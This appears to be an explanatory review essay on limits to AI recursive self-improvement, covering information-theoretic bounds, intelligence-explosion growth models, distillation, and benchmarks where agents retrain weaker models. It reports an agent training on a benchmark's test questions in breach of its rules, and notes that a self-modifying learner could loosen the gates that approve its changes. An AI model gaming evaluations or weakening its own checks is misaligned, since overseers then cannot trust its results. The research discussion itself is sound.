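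The difficulty Löb's theorem causes depends on the kind of rewrite. If the new code is a faster routine that gives the same answers as the old one, a proof about that routine is enough, and the machine does not have to trust its own logic in general. If the new code will go on rewriting itself using the same axioms, the machine has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. The design does not limit how capable the machine can become, but it also does not guarantee that the machine will find even one useful rewrite.

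In practice, nobody knows how to prove that a change to the billions of numbers in a neural network will make it more useful, so working systems rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues tried to approximate the ideal machine with coding agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding benchmarks and its potential for further self-improvement. A laboratory that always keeps the top scorer may therefore be discarding agents that would produce better successors.

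### Two limits on information

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in has a respectable mathematical relative. The *algorithmic information* in an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The reason is simple: joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f gives a program that prints f(x). A trained network therefore contains little more algorithmic information than the training program and everything that went into it, including the data and any random numbers.

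The second limit is the *data processing inequality*. Suppose that data X come from some source W, and a designer computes Y from X without consulting W again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since Y depends on W only through X, it cannot reveal more about W than X does. If a blurred photograph would look the same whether a number plate ended in 3 or 8, no amount of sharpening will show which it was.

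Synthetic data can have value and a short program can produce a great player, although these limits seem to imply otherwise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show that the limits leave something out. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both easy to describe, yet without any human games they produce a superhuman player with megabytes of learned weights.

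Algorithmic information depends on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run. A short program that searched every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly if a computer could finish the search. Perfect chess therefore contains very little algorithmic information, less than a long file of random digits. A limit on algorithmic information cannot keep a program below human level, because this quantity does not separate good players from bad ones. Training puts what the rules already imply into a form that a player can use within seconds.

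The data processing inequality does not stop a chess program from finding the best move, because that move depends only on the rules and the position, which the program has in full. The inequality does apply when the answer depends on something outside the computer. A system cannot work out the result of an experiment that its data do not determine, however clever it is. But it can run the experiment or ask somebody to, and the inequality no longer applies once new data come in. None of this depends particularly on the designer's ability.

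Finzi and colleagues replace the unlimited observer of classical theory with one that has only a certain amount of time, T. Among all the programs P that run within that time, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions. For the program that minimizes the sum, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure this observer can learn, and the second measures what still looks random to the observer.

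On these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast program can tell from real randomness. For an observer limited to fast programs, the random-looking part grows by more than

n − k − nε − c,

where ε is a tiny allowance for lucky guesses and c is a constant. A 256-bit seed can thus become a million bits that look almost entirely random. (The result relies on the standard but unproven assumption that such generators exist.) But the new information is only noise, with almost no epiplexity. For learnable structure the theorems guarantee much less. They show only that some data have epiplexity growing at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is very slow.

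Experiments give better evidence for structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what happens to a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps, when a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so a short program can generate a lot for a learner to discover, but not every short program does. High epiplexity also doesn't ensure that the discoveries will be useful for any particular task.

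### Learning after self-modification

A system that changes how it learns can also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied learners that alter the family of rules they can represent. They asked whether enough examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, will bring the learner close to the best rule in the family, whatever that distribution is.

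The answer depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. If G contains every rule that the learner could ever reach by modifying itself, the guarantee holds if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

A learner might divide points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score by its own measure. With 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even ones set by coin tosses, so a perfect score on those points gives no reason to trust the prediction for the next one. If the degree can rise without limit, the same can happen with any number of points.

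To prevent this, the paper proposes two conditions that every change must meet. The change must lower the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required improvement. It must also keep the learner within a family of rules whose capacity the designers capped in advance, based on the amount of training data. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at R₀ and the best rule in the capped family has error R*, the learner can make at most (R₀ − R*)/τ changes. With a starting error of 30%, a best possible error of 10% and a required improvement of one percentage point, the limit is 20 changes.

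This is a real ceiling, but it comes from the capped family, and more data can justify a higher cap. The designer's ability does not appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gates also need protection, since a learner that could edit them might loosen them to get more of its changes approved.

The theorem fits trained AI only loosely. A program with b bits of memory can hold at most 2ᵇ different rules, so its VC dimension is at most b, and every real computer meets the theorem's condition. For a large network, though, b is so big that the resulting guarantee is useless. The network may still predict well without it, because the guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, and large networks often predict well on real data even though they have the capacity to memorise random labels. A system that chooses its own experiments or plays against itself also violates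 the theorem's assumption that examples are independent. In practice, the theorem still gives a reason not to let a system rewrite itself repeatedly to do better on the same small test.

### When a teacher can leave

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies lifting by asking when a student can stop consulting its teacher and still be certain of answering every future question correctly. A hidden rule determines the correct answer to each yes-or-no question. The teacher answers correctly, and the student knows in advance which family of rules the hidden rule belongs to.

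In Lu's worked example, the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives yes if the total is odd. The student asks about 3, 5 and 6 and is told no, yes and yes. Two rules fit these answers. One adds the ones and twos digits, while the other uses only the fours digit, and they give different answers for 1. The question about 6 added no information, because its answer followed from the first two. If the student had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule and could have answered for every number without further help.

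In general the rule has the form

f(x) = θ · φ(x) mod 2,

where φ(x) is a list of features of x, each 0 or 1, and θ marks which of them count. The student can be certain exactly when the feature lists of its questions span those of all possible inputs, meaning that adding some of them together, mod 2, can produce any of the others. If r independent lists are enough for this, then r well-chosen questions are enough too. No method can always manage with fewer, because there are 2ʳ possible rules and each answer at best halves the number remaining.

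This depends on knowing the family of rules and which questions cover it. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply that knowledge for arbitrary programs. Suppose a procedure could take any two programs and return a finite list of inputs guaranteed to reveal any difference between them. We could give it one program that always answers no and another that answers yes on input t exactly when some chosen computation finishes within t steps. Running both programs on the listed inputs would show whether that computation ever finishes, but Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case.

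People who train AI systems have neither a perfect teacher nor a known family of rules, so they have to settle for a low error rate, and even that takes some care. In one of Lu's experimental conditions, the student dismissed its teacher once its own predictions stopped changing, and in 193 of 600 trials its error rate was still above the 2% target when it did. Checking the student on fresh examples worked better. In another condition, this check allowed the teacher to leave in 91% of trials, and the error never exceeded the target.

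Lu also proves a limit on self-revision. If a computer with access to some resource A can carry out the whole process, including every change to the part that makes the improvements, then any problem the process learns to decide was already decidable using A, because one fixed program could simulate the entire process. This limit does not restrict speed or skill. A system can improve enormously within it, as a chess program would in going from clumsy to superhuman.

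No matter how often a system improves itself, it cannot work out information that only a person has. For example, if someone privately chooses between two goals and nothing else reveals the choice, the system cannot work out which one to pursue, but a single truthful message from that person is enough to tell it.

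## Growth models of repeated improvement

Gains that halve each round produce a ceiling, as in Chalmers's example. If the first round of improvement makes a system 20% more capable, the next 10%, then 5%, and so on, its capability levels off at about 1.46 times the starting level. A steady 10% gain per round starts slower but passes that level in the fourth round and reaches 2.59 times the starting level after ten.

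Shrinking gains do not always produce a limit, though. If the gains are 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on (20% divided by the round number), capability eventually passes every level. But growing tenfold takes about 65,000 rounds, so in practice this would look like a ceiling.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the outcome depends on the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking power a system gains by using what it has to develop faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, k rose, and each time the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. When k reached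 1.0006, the count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The successor curve 40 + 0.7c follows the same arithmetic. Its k is 0.7, because each gain is 0.7 times the one before, and progress stops at about 133. If k were 0.99, the same first gain of 10 points would lead to a total gain of 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000 points.

Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because each further step in performance takes exponentially more computation. Work w might then produce an improvement of only log w, and adding that improvement to the work raises the result only to log(w + log w). With w = 100 and logarithms to base 10, the improvement goes from 2 to 2.0086 and then barely changes. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI is only a small part of the world economy but gradually speeds it up. In the "explosion", k is far above 1 because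 an AI can use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, whereas people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster.

Only the fizzle scenario ends near human level. In it, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such machines accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people remain cheaper to produce. Human level matters here because von Neumann's existence proves that a mind like his can be built, but it gives no reason to think that a better one would be impossible or too expensive.

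### Deriving the growth condition

Yudkowsky left the size of the returns as an open problem. Economists have since tried to measure a related quantity, starting from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β).

S is the quality of AI software, which covers algorithms, training data and everything else except the computers. R is the research effort at a given moment, and a is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β reflects how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

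Let r be the number of times software quality S doubles when cumulative research effort E doubles once. Then S is proportional to E^r. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. During each doubling, research goes twice as fast as during the previous one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

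time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

For r = 2 this ratio is 0.71, so progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinitely many later ones all happen within the next two and a half years. For r = 1 every doubling takes a year. For r = 0.5 the ratio is 2, so the first four doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years.

An r below 1 means that growth slows but has no ceiling, whereas a k below 1 does imply a limit. With r = 0.5, software improves by the same amount every year, becoming eight times as good after 7 years and a thousand times as good after 999. Even with r = 0.25, when each doubling takes eight times as long as the last, software never stops improving.

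Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more general ratio, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is lower when researchers duplicate more work and when extra thinking is less useful without extra computing power. Under their central assumptions, p is about 0.3, so each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last for r = 2 and 1.23 times as long for r = 0.5. A p below 1 makes growth speed up or slow down more gently, but the threshold between the two is still r = 1.

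### Estimates of r

Estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several kinds of AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with a new one based mainly on how quickly AI models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

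| Estimate | What improved | Central r | Range | Next doubling takes (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times as long |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software overall | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times as long |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times as long |
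| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times as long |

The figure of 1.2 rests on a series of large, rough adjustments that nearly cancel out. Davidson and Houlden started with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, which open up new easy discoveries, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time.

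Tadepalli's estimate is simpler but no more reliable. It calculates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, but the two rates come from different periods. The efficiency rate combines estimates from four sources, the highest of which is thirteen times the lowest. Depending on which of the four is used, r ranges from about 0.1 to about 1.4.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of network with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they attributed only a factor of about 2.6 to improvements that help equally at every scale. They attributed the rest to changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. If they are right, past software progress relied heavily on growing computing power, and it may not continue at the same rate if computing power stays fixed.

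More precise data would still leave the long run uncertain. Ord points out that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole curve, and measurements cover only part of it. An r of 1.5 today is evidence for acceleration, but r could fall below 1 next year.

In the simplest version, a doubling of software means running twice as many copies of the same AI on the same computers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it can happen without any AI becoming more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden count gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent number of extra copies. Tadepalli objects that this treats quantity as a substitute for quality, as if enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore does not settle whether a designer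 can build something more able than itself.

### Where a ceiling enters the models

These models have no ceiling for any constant value of r. Davidson and Houlden assume a ceiling, which they call the effective limits of software. In their simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at those limits. If r starts at 1.2, progress speeds up for the first sixth of the doublings, until r drops below 1, and then slows.

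They estimate the limits by comparing AI with human learning. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸. Software could then become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. They think it could improve well beyond that, because a brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, and a similar learner with more and better data might do much better. They estimate that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI takes over the research.

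In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty is wider still. But the calculation does include human level, in a way that counts against a ceiling there. Human brains show that the first factor of 10,000 is achievable, and an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could also use far more computing power and data than any person does.

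### The time each generation takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps, because a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time* and proves that it determines whether growth can be truly explosive, in the sense of passing every finite level by some fixed date. That happens if and only if

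- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- capability rises without limit from one generation to the next.

In 1985, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. If the times for successive improvements shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite and the series never ends, however large the improvements are.

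In practice, generation times can't shrink to zero. In the earlier example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, roughly how long developers now need to train a leading model, and the eleventh takes eleven days. Progress could keep that pace only if training became much faster or each generation brought several doublings. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once generation times stopped falling, and eventually level off at a ceiling.

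A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can improve but not the level it can reach. Capability that grew by a steady 10% a year would never explode in Ord's sense, but it would have no ceiling either.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers, human or artificial, need computers to test their ideas. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say the two main obstacles to runaway AI self-improvement are experiments that need a lot of computing power and training runs that take months, though they think there may be ways around both. If better thinking can reduce the need for large experiments, through careful design or smaller tests, a fixed stock of computers need not hold research back. Otherwise, even a million additional AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

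The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how much the companies shifted from people to computers as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

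Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model give opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make up for scarce computers. But leading models also grew enormously over those years, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they counted experiments of that size instead, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

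The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%, so they assume that limited computing power slows research without stopping it. In their central case, giving an AI company 900 times as much research labour makes software progress eight times as fast.

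Even the pessimistic version, in which computers cap the research effort R, does not imply a ceiling. Jones's equation still gives a positive rate of improvement, and with β = 1 software improves by the same amount every year. The cap on R depends on the number of machines, not on how intelligent their first designers were.

### Hardware, energy and the wider economy

Vinding broadens this argument in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, he argues, and getting more of both would require expanding the whole economy. On this view, intelligence can explode only if the economy can. He borrows the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones. Intel has therefore been a self-improving system of people and machines for decades, yet its growth has slowed.

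Vinding is right that software can't improve indefinitely unless something else improves too. But Intel's revenue is a poor measure of whether the loop worked, because it also depends on competitors and market size. Chips themselves improved greatly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that each doubling of all research inputs in hardware produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar.

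That figure is consistent with Thorstad's evidence that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in total, while research effort increased eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about five, so r was still far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Intel's loop did not produce runaway growth because people did most of the research, and their number did not grow in proportion to the quality of the chips.

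Davidson and colleagues therefore treat hardware as two further feedback loops that AI might eventually run. Their figures are rough judgements and do not account for regulation or other human obstacles.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| Better chips | Many months, to produce them in quantity | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
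| More chips | Years, to build factories | About 80% | 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

They are most confident about chip production because doubling the number of robots could double the number they build, as long as raw materials last. So if software stalled, progress could resume later at the pace of construction. The energy that computation requires and the sunlight that reaches the Earth limit the hardware loops, rather than anything about people.

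### Work that AI cannot do

The models considered so far mostly start after AI has taken over the research. Until then, people still do some of the work and could slow progress. Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. *Capability* in this narrower sense is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, automating half of the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, while automating 90% can raise it about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread across more and more tasks.

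Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. Tadepalli found that this happened in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the published range, and warned against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it doesn't capture the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu.

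This model uses human level only as a unit of measurement. The share of human tasks that AI can do cannot exceed 100%, and any superhuman skill at a task counts as efficiency. To estimate how fast this share is growing, Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord cautions that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI did the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The time horizon could therefore become infinite while the AI still lacked some human skills, and the share of tasks could level off at 100% while the AI was still improving.

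In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong the loop is today, with people still in it. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. On their rough figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes research at least 15% more productive. The effect so far has been about 9%, even using a self-reported speed-up at Anthropic that they consider too high. They think the effect is growing, so progress could become self-sustaining later.

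The same paper describes how a strong loop could stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve. AI is more likely to speed up work with results that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than work like designing a new kind of network. Practical skills for which there is little training data might also lag behind.

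The limit set by tasks that AI can't improve is the most likely of the limits in these models to fall near human level, because those tasks would still depend on human judgement or human data. But the list of such tasks is an input to the models, so we can't use the models to determine whether AI can learn to do that work from people, or get better at it than the people it learned from.

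## Experiments in which stronger AI systems train weaker ones

The share of AI research that machines can take over depends partly on whether they can learn it from someone who already does it. Experiments in which a stronger AI system trains a weaker one test this under the easiest conditions, because the teacher already has the ability that the student lacks. Developers routinely train models this way, and the student usually improves a good deal. But students do not always improve more when the teacher is stronger, and some of the strongest models of 2026 have turned out to be mediocre trainers.

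### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Suppose a large network, the teacher, sorts photographs into dogs, wolves and buses. For each photograph it computes a score z for every class and turns the scores into probabilities:

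pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. If the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for bus, then τ = 1 gives 88%, 12% and under 1%, while τ = 2 gives 69%, 25% and 6%. The student, a smaller network, gets the same photograph and adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. It can learn from the teacher's probabilities that this dog looks far more like a wolf than like a bus, which it couldn't learn from the ordinary label "dog".

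Training usually combines both kinds of information by minimising

(1 − λ) · (error against the correct labels) + λ · (distance from the teacher's probabilities),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets.

Language models can learn in the same way, with the teacher giving probabilities for possible next words instead of for dogs and wolves. A simpler but cruder method is to train the student to reproduce answers the teacher has written. The student then practises only on the teacher's good answers and never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next word at each step.

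The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Chinese open models, compares distillation with practising alone. The starting model had 8 billion parameters and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems with checkable answers, raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen model raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many. The student kept what it had learned because the training had changed its weights.

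### When a better teacher produces a worse student

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan trained small image-recognition networks with teachers of increasing size and found that more accurate teachers often produced less accurate students. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a small network trained by standard distillation was slightly less accurate than the same network trained without a teacher, and the most accurate teacher produced the least accurate student.

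A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, an effect researchers call the *capacity gap*. In a hypothetical example, a teacher answers 70% of questions correctly and the student can reproduce 90% of those correct answers, so the student scores 63%. A better teacher answers 90% correctly but uses subtler methods, and the student can reproduce only 65% of its correct answers, so the student scores 58.5%.

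Cho and Hariharan's remedy was to stop training the teacher early, which left it with simpler behaviour that the student could copy. They also tried a chain of teachers, each smaller than the last, but this did not help. Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found the opposite in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2020). They had a ten-layer network teach a four-layer one, which then taught a two-layer one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the two-layer student scored 70.2% without a teacher, 72.6% when the ten-layer network taught it directly, and 73.5% with the intermediate teacher. The intermediate teacher therefore added about one percentage point, but it required training an extra network.

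The second cause they suggested is that large networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer. A teacher that puts 99.9% on "dog" gives the student hardly more information than the label does.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied the gap between teacher and student in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the student's errors first fell and then rose. The turning point depended on how well the student could learn, which depends on its size and training data. The teacher's size mattered only through how well the teacher predicted text. A student trained on enough ordinary data catches up with a distilled one. Distillation saves computing power when a teacher already exists or will train many students, but training a teacher for a single student is generally a waste.

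*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Yuetai Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned less from long chains of reasoning than from short ones, and less from a large teacher than from a smaller one. Mixing easier examples with harder ones worked better than using the harder ones alone. Adding short examples to the long ones raised one 3-billion-parameter model's scores by more than eight points on two mathematics tests.

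The capacity gap is not a reason to expect more capable designers to build worse successors, because the successor curve describes the best system a designer can build. A strong designer can use a weaker model as the teacher, stop the teacher's training early, or write simpler explanations. It only has to find out which of these the student needs. Some students also outperform the models that trained them.

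### Agents that run the training

In the distillation experiments, people chose the teacher, the data and the procedure. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves such choices to AI agents. Each agent gets a small *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and must improve its score on one test. The agent has ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starting code or data. It may use any training method, but may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. There are 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests.

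In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, while the developers' own tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The untrained models scored 7.5% when just asked the questions, but 18.1% when most of the prompts included a few worked examples, so a large part of the agents' apparent success was teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected good formatting and instruction-following alone to be enough for about 30%.

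The agents did beat the developers on some narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model has to write a correct command for another program, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was training a model for this one test. In runs for three of the four base models, the same agent broke the rules by training on the test's own questions, which are publicly available in a file labelled "train". Runs caught cheating get the untrained model's score, so the 89% run passed the check, but the agent's average on function calling was only 31%.

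Function calling also accounts for the best agent's entire lead over the untrained models. Without it, and with the other six tests kept in their original proportions, Opus 4.6 falls to 18.9%, below the 19.4% scored by the untrained models with worked examples. No agent in the March results does clearly better than 19.4%. As an attempt to raise weaker models' capability, the first round was close to a failure, even though the agents were far more capable than the models they were training.

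Later agents did much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.2% on the same seven tests, and still averaged 31.5% without function calling.

The current version of the benchmark, 1.2, drops the function-calling test, so its scores are not comparable with older ones. This changes the ranking of the agents. On all seven tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scores 32.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 36.2%, but on the remaining six, Kimi K3 leads with 33.8% to Sol's 31.5%. The score for the developers' versions falls from 51.1% to 48.4%.

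*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard figures from early November 2026 for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 53.7%, compared with 61.2% for the developer's version.

| Test | Untrained | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 3.3 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 13.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
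| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 41.9 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 13.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena Hard) | 3.4 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| Weighted average | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

The agent closed more than four fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's trained model, and its models outscored the developer's on three tests. However, it trained a separate model for each test, which is easier than training one model to do everything. Most of the remaining gap is in competition mathematics, where the agent's model scored less than half as much as the developer's.

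### Stronger teachers against self-improvement

If general ability makes a good trainer, a leading model should improve a weaker system more than that system can improve itself. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model ran in a minimal *harness*, the software around a model that manages its instructions, tools and memory. In each run, an "improver" had ten three-hour rounds to retrain the model, rewrite the harness, or both. In the "Self" runs, the system was its own improver, and each new version became the improver for the next round. In the other runs, the improver was GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which stayed the same throughout.

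Some runs had a broad goal, such as better reasoning, and others left the direction open. The improver did not know in either case which tests would follow. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on the tests that fit each goal.

| Goal | Test | Start | Self | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Science (GPQA Diamond) | 65.2 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Open | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
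| Reasoning | Science (GPQA Diamond) | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Using tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

Self has the best score in four of the six rows, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the system worse in four. The system could get worse because the environment accepts any new version that runs, whether or not it is better.

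Results were just as mixed in a third group of runs, in which the improver knew the test and could ask for scores on it. In mathematics, Sol brought the system to 70.0% and Self brought it to 60.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, Self reached 18.0%, Sol 13.5% and Astra 6.7%. On the factual questions, Self fell from 82.0% to 65.6%, and both teachers did better.

These figures are too noisy to rank the improvers. The mathematics test has 30 questions, so the rise from 53.3% to 56.7% is one more correct answer, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about nine points. Self's gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks, from 11 to 13 out of 89. Qu and colleagues describe the mathematics, science and factual scores as averages over three attempts, but every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. Averages of three attempts usually wouldn't, so the scores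 may be based on less data than described. Each combination of goal and improver also had only one run.

Scores on untargeted tests changed by as much as the intended gains. The self-improvement run aimed at knowledge lowered the science score by 12.2 points and raised the mathematics score by 13.4. The largest gain in mathematics, 16.7 points, came from the run aimed at tool use, while the run aimed at reasoning produced no gain in mathematics. Either the training had large side effects or much of the change was due to chance.

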